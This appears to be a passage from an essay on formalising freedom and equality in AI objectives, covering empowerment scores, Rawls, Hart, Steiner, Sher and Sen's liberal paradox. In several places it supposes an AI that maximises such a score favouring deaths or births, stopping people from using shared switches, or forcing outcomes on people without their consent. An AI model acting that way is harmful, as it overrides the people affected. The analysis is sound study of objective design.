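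A clear advantage of goal-attainment capability for such comparisons is that it can't be higher than 1. Philosophers worry that a "utility monster", who enjoys everything enormously, would be entitled to everyone's resources under a rule that adds up satisfaction. Heitzig and Potham's measure avoids this problem because an intense desire to reach the station counts the same as a mild one.

The number of goals has no such limit, and a detailed description can inflate it, as with the tables in the pub. Suppose the AI has much more information about Lena than about Omar, so it records eight versions of everything she can do but only one of everything he can do. Her score goes up by 3 bits although her life hasn't changed. At ξ = 1, the best division of the four hours changes from two each to at least three for Omar, because Lena looks much freer than she is. The AI would shift help away from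 people whose lives it describes in detail and towards people it has little information about.

Adding up bits avoids this error, because multiplying Lena's number of options by eight adds 3 bits to her score under every plan and leaves the ranking of plans unchanged. But it does so by ignoring who has fewer options, which is why it gave (4, 4) and (16, 1) the same score.

Differences in how well people choose also affect the comparison. If Omar and Lena have the same ten options, but β is 3 for Omar and 2 for Lena, his power is 2.25 bits and hers is 1.02. At ξ = 1, her penalty is more than twice his. The larger penalty is sensible if Lena has dementia and needs more help to get what she wants. But if the AI wrongly treats her unusual choices as errors, it will give her priority for a problem she doesn't have.

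*Equal Endowments as Undominated Diversity* (Van Parijs, 2016) proposes a way to compare people with different tastes and talents without a common scale. One person's endowment counts as worse than another's only if everybody, judging by their own idea of a good life, would prefer the other's. This works well for severe disadvantages that everyone would want to avoid, but it leaves most pairs of people unranked. If even one eccentric prefers Lena's situation to Omar's, Lena doesn't count as worse off than Omar.

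### Who counts

P adds up penalties over a list of people, and the axioms don't determine who belongs on it. When an AI applies the formula on a very large scale, Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics and disputes about who counts as human.

Anonymity gives children on the list the same standing as adults, but inequality aversion then gives very young children far more weight. A newborn who can't yet pursue any goal has close to 0 bits and a penalty close to 1, while an adult with 10 bits has a penalty of about 0.001. At ξ = 1, giving the child a first reliable choice between two things is worth more than any possible gain to 500 such adults. An AI that ran a country this way would neglect almost everybody over the age of five. Glisic's survey avoids this by giving older people's answers more weight, which anonymity forbids.

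Births and deaths cause a more serious problem. If the AI adds people to the list when they are born, every birth lowers P, because everyone with finite power adds a penalty. Two people with four options each have a combined score of 1. A third person with sixteen options would lower it to 0.83, even though nobody has lost anything. If the AI also removes people when they die, a death raises P. In the (16, 1) case, killing Lena would raise it from −0.09 to 4.

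Averaging the penalties would improve the score when the least free person dies, a defect Glisic noticed in averages. It would also violate the axiom about infinitely powerful people, because adding such a person would raise the score. Adding up bits would reward the AI for creating people, which Glisic's population correction was meant to prevent.

The AI could instead keep the dead on the list with a score of 0 bits. Killing someone who still had choices would then lower P. But killing Lena would score the same as leaving her alive with a single option, because she has 0 bits either way. If the list also includes people who might be born, they have 0 bits until they exist. Each birth then brings a large gain, so the AI has a reason to bring about as many births as the list has places for. Somebody would have to decide how many possible people to include.

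Heitzig and Potham count only humans in their score, P, so an AI can't raise it by empowering itself or its copies. But P also doesn't reflect a growing gap in power between people and machines. In their example, a robot does research and shares all its results, some of which only the robot can understand. P goes up because people become somewhat more powerful, even though the robot becomes much more powerful.

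If AI systems counted, each copy with little power would add a penalty of nearly 1, as a newborn does. A company that ran a million restricted copies of a model would then create a million claims on the AI's help, each stronger than that of almost any adult human.

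## Whether everyone can have equal freedom at once

Omar and Lena compete for the AI's time, but neither interferes with the other when using their options. People often do interfere with each other, and a rule against trampling then has to determine whose choice takes priority. The traditional answer is that each person may have as much freedom as is compatible with everyone else having the same.

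### Kant, Spencer and Rawls

Kant's *The Science of Right* defines an action as right if it "can coexist along with the freedom of the will of each and all" under a universal law. The test applies to what people do to each other, not to their wishes or motives. A baker who loses customers to a cheaper rival has no complaint, because the rival has frustrated a wish without forcing anyone to do anything. A rich man who gives nothing to a beggar also passes, since Kant leaves benevolence to ethics. Kant allows the use of force to stop anyone who violates the principle, and describes this as hindering a hindrance to freedom.

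Kant hoped to determine what belongs to each person "with mathematical exactness", but this principle only rules out some laws and doesn't determine which of the others to adopt. If Omar wants a field for football and Lena wants it for her sheep, "whoever arrives first may use it" and "neighbours take turns" could both be laws for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy* explains that Kant thought people also have a duty to live under a common legal order. Such an order can choose between the two laws.

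Spencer, in *Social Statics* (1851), lets each man do whatever he wants, "provided he infringes not the equal freedom of any other man". He considers forbidding people to cause each other pain instead, but rejects the idea because some people take offence without good reason. For example, a Protestant who keeps his hat on during a Catholic procession annoys the crowd, but Spencer blames the crowd's intolerance. He admits that his own law permits harsh language and disgusting habits, because a rude man leaves everyone else free to be just as rude.

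The same reasoning seems to permit punching, as long as everyone may punch everyone. Spencer says that a murderer is freer than his victim, but someone with a bruised arm can still hit back. To rule out mutual punching, Spencer needs another of his wordings, which gives each person the "fullest liberty" that others can have as well. People can presumably do more where nobody punches anyone. But this compares amounts of freedom, and although Spencer thought such comparisons were almost always possible, he gave no unit for measuring freedom.

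John Rawls's first principle of justice originally gave everyone an equal right to "the most extensive total system" of basic liberties that all could share. *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority* (Rawls, 1981) lists these as freedom of thought and conscience, political liberties, freedom of association, the liberty and integrity of the person, and the rights that come with the rule of law. Only another basic liberty can justify limiting a basic liberty. For example, a government may not take the vote away from a group because its members keep blocking policies that would make the country richer, even if they would share in the gains.

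### Hart's objection

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1973 that the phrase "most extensive" could not serve the purpose Rawls gave it.

1. Among the systems of basic liberties that everyone could have equally, Rawls's principle selects the most extensive.
2. Basic liberties conflict, so no system can include all of them in full. If anyone at a meeting may interrupt, nobody can count on finishing a speech.
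3. Two systems can therefore each contain a liberty that the other lacks. One lets everybody interrupt and the other lets everybody finish, and both treat people equally.
4. Since neither system contains the other, someone who calls one of them more extensive must have a way to weigh interrupting against finishing.
5. What makes rules of debate better is that finishing a speech matters more to people than interrupting one. They don't provide a larger quantity of liberty.

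Choosing the most extensive system therefore requires a view about which liberties matter.

Carter would dispute the fifth step. He points out in the interview with Carter and Costella that people who call for the "most extensive" or "equal" liberty usually assume that freedom comes in degrees. If it does, and if it can be measured by physical extension, an AI could rank the two systems without considering what matters to anyone.

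The philosopher Charles Taylor's best-known example makes this hard to accept. Communist Albania banned religion but had few traffic lights, while Britain allowed religion and had many. Traffic lights stop far more movements in a day than a ban on worship does, so a simple count of obstructed movements might rank Albania as the freer country. Carter's side can answer that Albania enforced its ban with prison, which stops nearly every movement a person could make. That is a good answer for Albania, but it would help less with an AI that could prevent only worship, for example by locking the churches during services, because measured freedom would hardly change.

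### A fully adequate scheme

Rawls accepted that he had given no satisfactory criterion for adjusting the liberties to each other, and replaced "the most extensive total system" with "a fully adequate scheme". The scheme must be adequate for developing and using two abilities that Rawls attributes to citizens. *What Are Basic Liberties?*, a paper on his method, describes the main uses of these abilities as applying principles of justice to society's institutions, and forming, revising and pursuing an idea of how to live.

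Each liberty has what Rawls calls a central range of application, which the scheme must protect. A society may regulate a liberty within that limit but not restrict it. Rules about who speaks when are regulation, because not everyone can speak at once. A ban on arguing for a religious or political doctrine is a restriction. In Hart's example of a meeting, the rules may therefore stop people from interrupting a speaker, since finishing a speech is central to free speech and interrupting isn't.

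Rawls's approach would make the formula much less neutral, because a developer would have to give the AI a list of liberties and a theory of what citizens need them for. Liberties not on the list, such as keeping a dog, would have only a general presumption against interference. Rawls wanted a short list, because each addition risks bringing back the balancing he was trying to avoid. He also says that liberty as such has no priority.

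The revision also changes the AI's task from maximising liberty ("most extensive") to meeting a standard ("fully adequate"). Two schemes that both meet the standard are equally good under the first principle, even if people could do far more under one of them. Equality becomes easier to check, since Rawls requires only that every citizen has the same scheme. He doesn't require the scheme to provide equally for speech, voting and religion, and doubts that such a requirement would make sense.

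### Steiner's compossible rights

Hillel Steiner, whose fraction for measuring freedom Carter adapted, tried to prevent conflicts between liberties instead of weighing the liberties against each other. A set of rights is compossible if everyone can exercise all of their rights without preventing anyone else from doing the same. Rights to kinds of activity fail this test. If Omar has a right to hold concerts and Lena has a right to hold meetings, they may both need the village hall on Monday night.

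Steiner's solution is to make every right a title to a particular thing or place at a particular time. If Omar has the hall on Monday evenings and Lena has it on Tuesday evenings, neither takes up the other's time by using it, and nobody has to decide whether music matters more than politics to settle who may use it. People also have titles to their own bodies, so owning a knife doesn't entitle Omar to stab Lena. An AI could detect many violations with a map, a calendar and a register of owners, which makes this the easiest version of "no trampling" to program.

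Noise is harder because it crosses from one person's property into another's. Suppose Omar plays the trumpet in his flat and Lena hears it in hers. If any sound that crosses the wall violates her title, she can forbid his footsteps, and if none does, he can play at three in the morning. A legal limit would settle the matter, but limits of 0, 40 and 90 decibels all produce compossible rights. Choosing between them means deciding how much sleep matters compared with music, which is Hart's problem again.

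Harm can also come from many people at once, as with pollution. Suppose a town's air is safe up to 100 units of exhaust, and each of 1,000 drivers emits 0.2. If every trace of exhaust in someone's lungs is a trespass, nobody may drive. If only a harmful amount counts, no driver trespasses, yet residents breathe twice the safe level. Issuing 1,000 permits for 0.1 units each would keep the air safe, but somebody has to set the total at 100 and decide who gets the permits.

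The initial distribution of property is the most serious problem. Suppose Omar owns all the land and Lena owns only her body. They can both exercise all their rights at once, but Lena can't stand anywhere without Omar's permission. Spencer noticed that if landowners owned the whole earth, everyone else would live on it "by sufferance only", and concluded that equal freedom doesn't allow private property in land.

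Steiner keeps private property but gives everyone an equal claim to the value of natural resources, so Omar would owe Lena compensation. This is a form of left-libertarianism, which Carter and Costella discuss. Left-libertarianism accepts markets and attributes unjust inequality to what people bring to them. Steiner's proposal is a much fairer starting point, but an AI would need to know what the land is worth, which depends on what people want to do with it. It would also have to decide whether people born later get a share. A compossible distribution of titles is consistent, but it may not leave people equally free.

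### One lamp and two people

A small example shows how much control two people can have over the same thing. Omar and Lena share a room with one lamp, which is either on or off. Each of them acts on a switch, independently of the other. Let A be Omar's action, B be Lena's, and S be the lamp's state afterwards. I(A; S) is the information that Omar's action alone gives an observer about the lamp's state, and I(B; S) is the same for Lena's action.

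The information in both actions together is what Omar's action reveals plus what Lena's adds for someone who already knows his:

I(A, B; S) = I(A; S) + I(B; S | A).

The last term equals H(B | A) − H(B | S, A), where H is uncertainty. Because the actions are independent, knowing Omar's reveals nothing about Lena's, so H(B | A) = H(B). Extra knowledge can't increase uncertainty on average, so H(B | S, A) is at most H(B | S). It follows that

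I(B; S | A) ≥ H(B) − H(B | S) = I(B; S),

and therefore

I(A; S) + I(B; S) ≤ I(A, B; S) ≤ H(S) ≤ 1 bit.

The final step holds because a lamp with two states can't have more than one bit of uncertainty. So their two scores can't add up to more than 1, however they wire the room.

They can easily add up to less. Many staircases have a two-way circuit, with a switch at each end and a lamp that is on when the switches are in different positions.

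| Arrangement | Omar (bits) | Lena (bits) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Omar's switch works, and he sets it up or down equally often | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two-way circuit, each sets the switch up or down equally often | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-way circuit, each sets it down nine times in ten | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Each controls the lamp on alternate days | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Each has a separate lamp | 1 | 1 | 2 |

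In the second row, an observer who sees only Omar's switch learns nothing about the lamp, because Lena's is equally likely to be in either position. The two switches together determine the lamp's state, but sharing control equally leaves neither person with any predictable influence of their own.

Taking turns divides control equally without losing any, provided both people know whose day it is. If a hidden coin toss decided each evening whose switch worked, each person's action would match the lamp only three times in four, and each would have 0.19 bits instead of 0.5. When n people take turns, each has 1/n bits. Rawls counts this sort of scheduling as regulation. People can't take turns on decisions they make only once, such as whether to build a dam.

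The limit applies to what people actually do, so total empowerment can exceed it. Suppose Omar and Lena both leave their switches down every day. Each switch then carries 0 bits of information about the lamp, but each person could turn the lamp on or off at will, given what the other does. Each therefore has 1 bit of empowerment, for a total of 2. If either starts to use the switch at random, the other's empowerment falls to zero. An AI that maximised total empowerment would have a reason to keep both of them from touching the switches.

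The total also depends on whether people act independently. If Omar and Lena always agree and move their switches together, each person's action can reveal the lamp's state completely, and their scores add up to 2 bits. The total would be the same if Lena's switch were disconnected, because the extra bit would then measure her agreement with Omar rather than her control over the lamp.

Separate lamps remove the conflict because the room now has four possible states, and so up to 2 bits to share. They illustrate what Steiner's titles achieve when one person's actions don't spill over onto another's property. But suppose the lamps are in separate bedrooms with only a thin curtain between them, so that each room is dark only when both lamps are off. If each lamp is on half the time, Lena and Omar each have 0.31 bits of control over whether their own room is lit. An AI trying to give both of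 them more freedom could buy a thicker curtain, which would help Lena more than any rule about sharing the existing light.

### Voting as a shared switch

The economist Itai Sher, in a post for LSE Business Review, describes freedom as partly scarce and applies this idea to elections. Ann, Bob and Carol are choosing between two candidates, and each voter is equally likely to favour either one. Under majority voting, Ann's vote decides the result when Bob and Carol disagree, which happens half the time. If they instead pick one voter by lot to make the choice, she decides a third of the time. By this measure, majority voting gives every voter more control than the lottery does.

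Mutual information gives the opposite ranking if everyone knows who has won the draw. Ann then has 1 bit a third of the time, or 0.33 bits on average. Under majority voting, her vote matches the result three times in four, which gives only 0.19 bits. The two measures differ because the first depends on whether Ann's vote changed the result given how Bob and Carol voted, and she doesn't know their votes when she casts hers.

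Being decisive can't be all that matters. Under a rule that elects the first candidate if she gets an odd number of votes, every voter is always decisive, but nobody can tell which vote will help their candidate. With three voters, this rule works like the two-way circuit with a third switch added. Scoring an AI on decisiveness would require an extra condition, such as that a vote for a candidate must never make her lose.

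### Sher's menus of lotteries

In *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom* (2018), Sher develops a general way to value freedom when many people choose at once. What Ann can do depends on what others do, which depends on what they expect her to do, so the problem is circular. Sher borrows a solution from game theory. He predicts how everyone will behave and defines Ann's equilibrium menu as the set of outcomes she could bring about if everyone else behaves as predicted.

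Sher's working paper of the same title (2015) illustrates this with a bicycle. If Ann owns it, her menu is a list of places she can go. If it belongs to a whole community and is missing a third of the time, her menu becomes a list of lotteries, each with a two-thirds chance that she gets to a given place and a one-third chance that she stays at home.

Sher values such a menu with Arrow's formula for uncertain preferences, replacing the utility of each option with the average utility of each lottery. If the place Ann wants to go is worth 1 and staying at home is worth 0, her own bicycle is worth 1 and the shared one 0.67. In Sher's example, other people want to ride only a sixth of the time, but they keep the bicycle in their rooms in case they need it. If they stopped doing this, the shared bicycle would be worth 0.83 to Ann. The rule of common ownership is the same in both cases, so an AI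 couldn't work out her freedom from the rules alone.

The formula still has the weakness shown by Jill's choice of career, because an option Ann will certainly never use adds nothing. If she is so loyal that she would never criticise the government, a ban on criticism would not reduce her measured freedom, which Sher thinks many people would find unacceptable. He therefore adds a second value for access to things that matter for freedom, using Nehring and Puppe's weighted features. Each feature, such as criticising the government without punishment, adds its weight multiplied by the highest probability of it under any lottery on Ann's menu. Raising her chance of escaping punishment from 0.2 to 0.3 therefore adds as much as raising it from 0.9 to 1, whereas Heitzig and Potham's measure increases more for the second improvement.

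Sher proves that, if the overall value has the same mathematical form as the two parts and depends on nothing else, rising when either rises, it must be a weighted average:

value = α · (value from preferences) + (1 − α) · (value of access).

Somebody has to choose α and the weights of the features, so this is no more neutral than Rawls's list. Sher acknowledges this and sees separating the value judgements from the facts as one purpose of the paper. An AI would also need to predict everyone's behaviour, which may have more than one stable pattern. For example, people might hoard the bicycle or leave it outside, depending on what others do.

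Equilibrium menus also share empowerment's problem with unused switches. If Omar and Lena never touch the two-way circuit, each has a menu of "on" and "off". If both set their switches at random, each menu contains only a coin toss between the two. The method is right that shared things give people more freedom when they rarely want them at the same time, but you can't tell from the score alone whether people don't want to use something or have learned not to try.

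Valuing access can also conflict with efficiency. Economists call a situation inefficient if some change would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off, judged by their own preferences. Suppose everyone in a town is as loyal as Ann, and banning criticism would save a little money. Suppose also that the saving raises each resident's value from preferences by 0.02, while the ban lowers the value of access by 0.1. With α = 0.8, each person's score changes by 0.8 × 0.02 − 0.2 × 0.1 = −0.004, so an AI using the score would reject a ban that every resident wants. Sher connects this conflict to Sen's theorem about protected personal choices.

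Sher's LSE Business Review post gives a less artificial example. Joe sells the home he has owned for 30 years to a developer for $300,000. In another version, the authorities remove him by force and give him the same amount. In both versions the house is demolished and replaced by a shopping mall, but only in the first could Joe have refused. The right to refuse can also prevent a sale that would have benefited both sides, if Joe pretends that the house is worth more to him than it is. An AI whose only objective was to satisfy preferences, and which could tell that he was bluffing, would take the house and pay him.

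## Protected personal choices and Sen's impossibility result

Joe's right to refuse a sale puts his house in his protected sphere, the matters on which his choice should settle the outcome whatever others want. Most people would put their religion, clothes and books in theirs. An AI would need more than a list of these spheres to respect them. Sen (1970) proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that no rule that ranks outcomes by people's preferences can always protect even one personal matter for each of two people and also respect the preferences that everyone shares.

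### The prude, the lewd reader and the book

The theorem is about rules that take each person's ranking of the possible outcomes and produce one ranking for society. Sen set three conditions:

- The rule must work whatever people's preferences happen to be.
- If everyone prefers one outcome to another, society must rank it higher. Economists call this unanimity condition the Pareto principle.
- At least two people must each control a pair of outcomes, so that society ranks the pair as that person does. Sen had in mind outcomes that differ only in something private, such as whether someone sleeps on their back or their belly.

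Any rule that meets all three conditions will rank outcomes in a circle for some preferences. Sen's example has one copy of a racy novel and two possible readers, Prude and Lewd. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. Econlib's *Lady Chatterley's Lover or the Poverty of Social Choice* also presents this example as a circle.

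1. Lewd controls the choice between "Lewd reads" and "nobody reads". He would rather read, so society ranks "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads".
2. Prude controls the choice between "Prude reads" and "nobody reads". He would rather not read, so society ranks "nobody reads" above "Prude reads".
3. They both prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so society ranks "Prude reads" above "Lewd reads".
4. "Prude reads" is now above "Lewd reads", which is above "nobody reads", which is above "Prude reads".

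Whichever outcome society picks, society ranks another one higher. An AI whose objective gives every outcome a number can't represent this ranking, because if the first of three numbers is higher than the second and the second is higher than the third, the third can't be higher than the first. Its developer therefore has to give up one of Sen's conditions.

Lewd and Prude agree only that Prude reading the book is better than Lewd reading it, so unanimity only requires society to rank "Prude reads" above "Lewd reads". Prude's first preference is for nobody to read the book. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes a version of the story that wrongly makes "Prude alone reads" their joint first preference.

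Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, object that a single copy makes this a problem of allocation. Somebody has to decide who gets the book, so the two men aren't making separate private decisions. But the conflict remains if each has his own copy. Suppose Prude's ranking, from best to worst, is "nobody reads", "only Prude reads", "only Lewd reads", "both read", and Lewd's is "both read", "only Prude reads", "only Lewd reads", "nobody reads". Prude prefers not to read whatever Lewd does, and Lewd prefers to read whatever Prude does. Their rights therefore exclude everything except "only Lewd reads". Unanimity excludes that too, because both prefer "only Prude reads".

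The two rights can also concern different subjects. Suppose Omar controls the choice between x and y, and Lena controls the choice between z and w. Omar ranks the four outcomes w, x, y, z from best to worst, and Lena ranks them y, z, w, x. Omar's right puts x above y, and Lena's puts z above w. Both prefer y to z and w to x, so x is above y, y above z, z above w, and w above x. In the only remaining case, both people control the same pair, and their rights conflict whenever they disagree about it.

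### Walls that should match

The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed in 1974 that rights can conflict even without the unanimity condition. Suppose Omar and Lena can each paint their own bedroom white or yellow. Omar wants the two rooms to match, and Lena wants them to differ. Each has the right to decide between any two outcomes that differ only in the colour of their own room. In the list below, Omar's colour comes first.

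- Lena prefers white–yellow to white–white.
- Omar prefers white–white to yellow–white.
- Lena prefers yellow–white to yellow–yellow.
- Omar prefers yellow–yellow to white–yellow.

Each preference concerns only the colour of that person's own walls, with the other's held fixed, yet together the preferences form a cycle. Gibbard's case requires stronger rights than Sen's theorem, which gives each person control over just one pair of outcomes. But it would be odd to let Lena choose her wall colour only if Omar's walls were white. Pattanaik and Xu think Sen's reasoning supports extending the right to every pair of outcomes that differ only in the colour of that person's walls.

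One repair Gibbard considered was to protect only unconditional preferences. If Lena wants yellow walls whatever colour Omar chooses, she gets them, but if her preference depends on his choice, it isn't protected. This removes the circle but leaves both Lena and Omar without protection in the case where they disagree. It also doesn't help with the book, because Prude's wish not to read it and Lewd's wish to read it are both unconditional.

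### Nozick's limits on what society may choose

Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that rights shouldn't affect how society ranks outcomes. People exercise their rights by fixing certain features of the world, such as the colour of their walls. Society then ranks only the outcomes that have those features.

If Omar paints his walls white and Lena paints hers yellow, Omar will be disappointed, but there is no contradiction, because he only had a right to choose his own colour. If Prude and Lewd each have a copy of the book, Lewd reads his and Prude doesn't, and their choices leave only one outcome, so there is nothing for society to rank.

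This approach fits the slogan, which pairs a quantity with a limit, but it avoids the circle by giving up unanimity. Prude and Lewd both prefer an outcome that the AI is not allowed to bring about by itself. Anyone who thinks an AI should always make a change that everybody wants will see this as a drawback.

Nozick's approach also requires someone to decide which features each person may fix. Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara (2003), in *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights*, discuss a similar proposal by the economist Michael Farrell. Farrell would group outcomes that differ only in private matters, let society choose a group, and let individuals settle the rest. He conceded that deciding where to draw the groups "is likely to remain a major political issue". This decision raises Hart's problem of conflicting liberties again, because a larger private sphere for one person can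 mean a smaller one for another.

### Trading and waiving rights

Prude could promise to read the book in exchange for Lewd's promise not to. Both would prefer this outcome to "only Lewd reads", and neither would lose a right against his will.

Gibbard formalised this idea. A person's right to replace one outcome with another lapses if using it would let other people's rights, or preferences everyone shares, lead to an outcome the person likes no better than the one they rejected. In the original one-book example, suppose Prude uses his right to replace "Prude reads" with "nobody reads". Lewd can then use his right to replace "nobody reads" with "Lewd reads", the outcome Prude likes least. Prude's right therefore lapses, and society chooses "Prude reads". *Collective Rationality — Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* (Karni, 1976) explains that Gibbard's version of the rights is consistent with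 Sen's other conditions.

But under the formula, Prude's preferences determine that he ought to give up his right, so an AI following it could give him the book without his agreement. He might refuse on principle to bargain over what he reads, just as Joe might refuse to sell his house at any price. If the AI needs Prude's actual consent, it can suggest the deal but can't guarantee the outcome both men prefer.

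Even if Prude and Lewd agree to a contract, both have a reason to cheat. When each has a copy of the book, Prude would rather leave his unread and Lewd would rather read his in secret. An AI could enforce the contract by watching both of them, but it would then be monitoring the kind of private activity their rights were supposed to protect.

In larger groups there may be no stable deal to enforce. Breyer and Gardner (1980) treated the exercise of rights as a game and found that voluntary cooperation doesn't always remove the paradox. With some preferences, every possible agreement leaves some group able to do better by breaking away. They also found that a stable agreement exists if all the players, or all but one, put their own issue first. Prude and Lewd don't meet this condition, because both care more about each other's reading than about their own.

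Gotoh and colleagues are even less sympathetic to Alon Harel and Shmuel Nitzan's formal model of trading rights, and deny that it should be called a libertarian solution. Still, trading rights seems reasonable when people negotiate for themselves, though much less so when an AI infers the terms and carries them out.

### Ignoring meddlesome preferences

Another reply is that Prude's wish to keep the book from Lewd shouldn't count, because what Lewd reads is none of Prude's business. Sen developed a version of this reply, and Kotaro Suzumura extended it. In their approach, a liberal person puts forward only preferences compatible with everyone's preferences about their own protected spheres.

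With one copy of the book, the protected preferences put "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads" and "nobody reads" above "Prude reads". If Prude is liberal, he drops his preference for "Prude reads" over "Lewd reads", because it would complete the circle. The preference is then no longer unanimous, and Lewd gets to read the book. Only one of the two men needs to be liberal in this sense. But the method fails for Omar and Lena's walls, because the protected preferences there form a circle on their own.

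Sen describes what a tolerant person would do voluntarily, whereas an AI that discarded people's preferences for them would be making the judgement itself, and could discard something important. Suppose Omar's room is purple, Lena's is orange, and each hates the other's colour but mildly likes their own. Each would gladly repaint if the other did too. An AI that counted only their preferences about their own rooms would have no reason to suggest repainting both, because it would count the change as a loss for each of them.

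A developer might drop the condition that the rule must work for all preferences, hoping that meddlesome ones are rare enough to ignore. This is especially hard to accept in the republican tradition, which holds that people are unfree if they depend on a master's goodwill. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* sketches a formal version of republican freedom, derives a similar conflict with unanimity, and argues that restricting the preferences people may have does not easily resolve the conflict. This seems right, because Lewd isn't secure in his choice of books if he can read them only as long as nobody minds.

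According to the science blog Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung proved that individual rights can still conflict with unanimity even when people can describe the same events in their own terms, so that Prude's "corrupting filth" can be Lewd's "literature".

### Rights as permission to act

The economists Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura argued in 1992 that Sen's definition doesn't describe ordinary rights correctly. Their example uses shirts, but it works just as well with the walls. Suppose the preferences, from best to worst, are:

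| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | white–white | yellow–yellow | white–yellow | yellow–white |
| Lena | white–yellow | yellow–white | white–white | yellow–yellow |

Omar and Lena paint at the same time, and neither knows what the other wants. If they are both cautious, each will avoid the colour that could lead to their worst outcome, so both will choose white. Lena would have preferred yellow walls next to Omar's white ones, so on Sen's definition society has violated her right, even though she chose white herself and nobody interfered with her.

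If both are optimists, each picks the colour that could lead to their best outcome, so Omar chooses white and Lena yellow. Their preferences and options are the same as before, but the outcome is different. A rule that determines the outcome from preferences and options alone can't represent this freedom, because it must give the same answer in both cases.

Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura instead describe rights with a game form, which lists what each person may do and what results from every combination of actions, but not what anyone wants. Lena's right to paint her walls means that she may use either colour and nobody else may lock up her paint. On the usual interpretation, nobody has violated a right if everyone has stuck to permitted actions. The circle disappears because a right no longer determines how society ranks anything.

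Pattanaik and Xu also consider a weaker version of Sen's definition, in which Lena's preference settles the matter only when there are exactly two possible outcomes and they differ only in her walls. This fits ordinary rights much better, at least if Lena knows what colour Omar's walls will be. But it turns back into Sen's definition if society's choices must be consistent in the sense that if society rejects y when x is the only alternative, it never chooses y when x is available.

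People who decide separately have no reason to produce consistent outcomes of this kind, but an AI that gives each outcome a fixed score and picks the highest will always produce them. Its developer therefore can't avoid Gibbard's circle by adopting the weaker right, unless an outcome's score can also depend on which other outcomes are available.

Game forms also have trouble with rights that depend on motives. Suppose an employer may dismiss workers for being late, but not for being Muslim. The employer takes the same action in both cases, so a list of permitted actions can't distinguish them. Pattanaik and Xu think nearly every right to do something involves a similar protection against punishment, and so depends on other people's motives. Some rights are simpler. For example, an AI could check whether the police had a warrant for an arrest without knowing why they wanted to make it. But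 to protect religious freedom, it would have to work out why the employer dismissed someone.

As Gotoh and colleagues note, later work also found versions of Sen's conflict within game forms. If Prude and Lewd each have a copy of the book and may do as they like with it, only Lewd reads it, although both would prefer that only Prude did. Sen replied that somebody still has to decide which actions to permit. Gotoh and colleagues give the example of a smoker and a non-smoker in a public place, where one game form permits the smoker to light up at will and another requires the non-smoker's consent. Specifying these rules clearly doesn't settle who ought to have the right.

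Gotoh and colleagues respond by letting people rank outcomes together with the procedures that produce them. For instance, they imagine a town where only men propose, and Ann marries Edwin. Whether a judge also proposed to her doesn't change who is married to whom, but it changes what she could have chosen, so they treat the two cases as different. They identify conditions under which a society could use such rankings to assign rights while respecting unanimity and avoiding a dictator. An AI built along these lines would have to score how something came about as well as the result. It could then distinguish Prude reading because he made a deal from Prude reading because the AI left him no alternative.

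### When private changes have public consequences

*The Liberal Ethics of Non-Interference* (Mariotti and Veneziani, 2017) starts from John Stuart Mill's view that society should leave people alone in matters that don't affect others, rather than from choices that belong to particular people, as Sen and Gibbard do. Its principle is that society shouldn't penalise someone after a change in their situation that leaves everyone else unaffected. The paper proves that any rule for social decisions that satisfies this principle and unanimity must be dictatorial, meaning one person's interests always prevail.

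Suppose society ranks A above B. One person's situation then changes in A, in B or in both, while everyone else's stays the same in each. If that person is still better off in A, then under the principle society must not switch to ranking B above A.

This modest-sounding condition rules out the usual ways of combining people's scores. For example, an AI that helps Omar and Lena can follow plan A or plan B. Omar then learns to drive, which gives him more options under either plan and doesn't affect Lena's. P is Heitzig and Potham's combined score, with ξ = 1.

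| Situation | Omar's options | Lena's options | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, before Omar learns to drive | 3 | 2 | 0.26 |
| Plan B, before Omar learns to drive | 1 | 4 | −0.32 |
| Plan A, after Omar learns to drive | 10 | 2 | 0.74 |
| Plan B, after Omar learns to drive | 3 | 4 | 0.78 |

The AI chooses plan A at first but switches to plan B once Omar can drive. He ends up with three options, as many as he had before he learned. Maximin gives the same result, because the person with fewer options has more of them under plan A before Omar learns to drive and under plan B afterwards.

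Adding up options avoids the problem in this case but not in others. Suppose plan A gives Omar five options and Lena one, while plan B gives Omar one and Lena four. The totals are 6 and 5, so the AI chooses plan A. If Omar becomes ill and would have only two options under plan A, that plan's total falls to 3, so the AI switches to plan B and leaves him with one.

The two-person case shows why the principle leads to dictatorship. Suppose Omar is better off in A, Lena is better off in B, and society chooses A. If Omar's stake shrinks but he is still better off in A, the principle forbids society from switching to B. Society also can't switch to B if Lena's stake grows, because shrinking her stake back to its original size would then return society to A while she was still better off in B, which the principle also forbids. The size of their stakes therefore can't matter, and Omar wins every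 such conflict with Lena, however little he gains and however much she loses.

Treating all their conflicts as ties wouldn't help. Suppose three outcomes give Omar and Lena scores of (3, 3), (2, 2) and (1, 4). Omar ranks the third outcome last, and Lena ranks it first. If these conflicts are ties, the first two outcomes each tie with the third, so they must also tie with each other, even though both people prefer the first to the second.

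The principle itself is the weak point. Mill was concerned with conduct that affects only the person who engages in it. Omar's driving lessons may be like that, but the choice between plans A and B isn't, since Lena gets two options under one and four under the other. Someone who favours helping those with less freedom would say that the AI is right to switch because Omar now needs less help. Whether the switch penalises him depends on what we compare it with. The theorem is therefore a weaker objection to protecting private choices than it first seems. It does show that a developer who wants the AI to consider how much each person gains or loses can't also promise that people's private efforts will never count against them.

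### Which AI objectives the theorems constrain

Sen's theorem constrains any AI objective that ranks outcomes by the preferences of at least two people, whether the AI learns those preferences from behaviour or from a survey. Learning them more accurately doesn't remove the constraint, because the circle arises even when the AI knows exactly what Prude and Lewd want.

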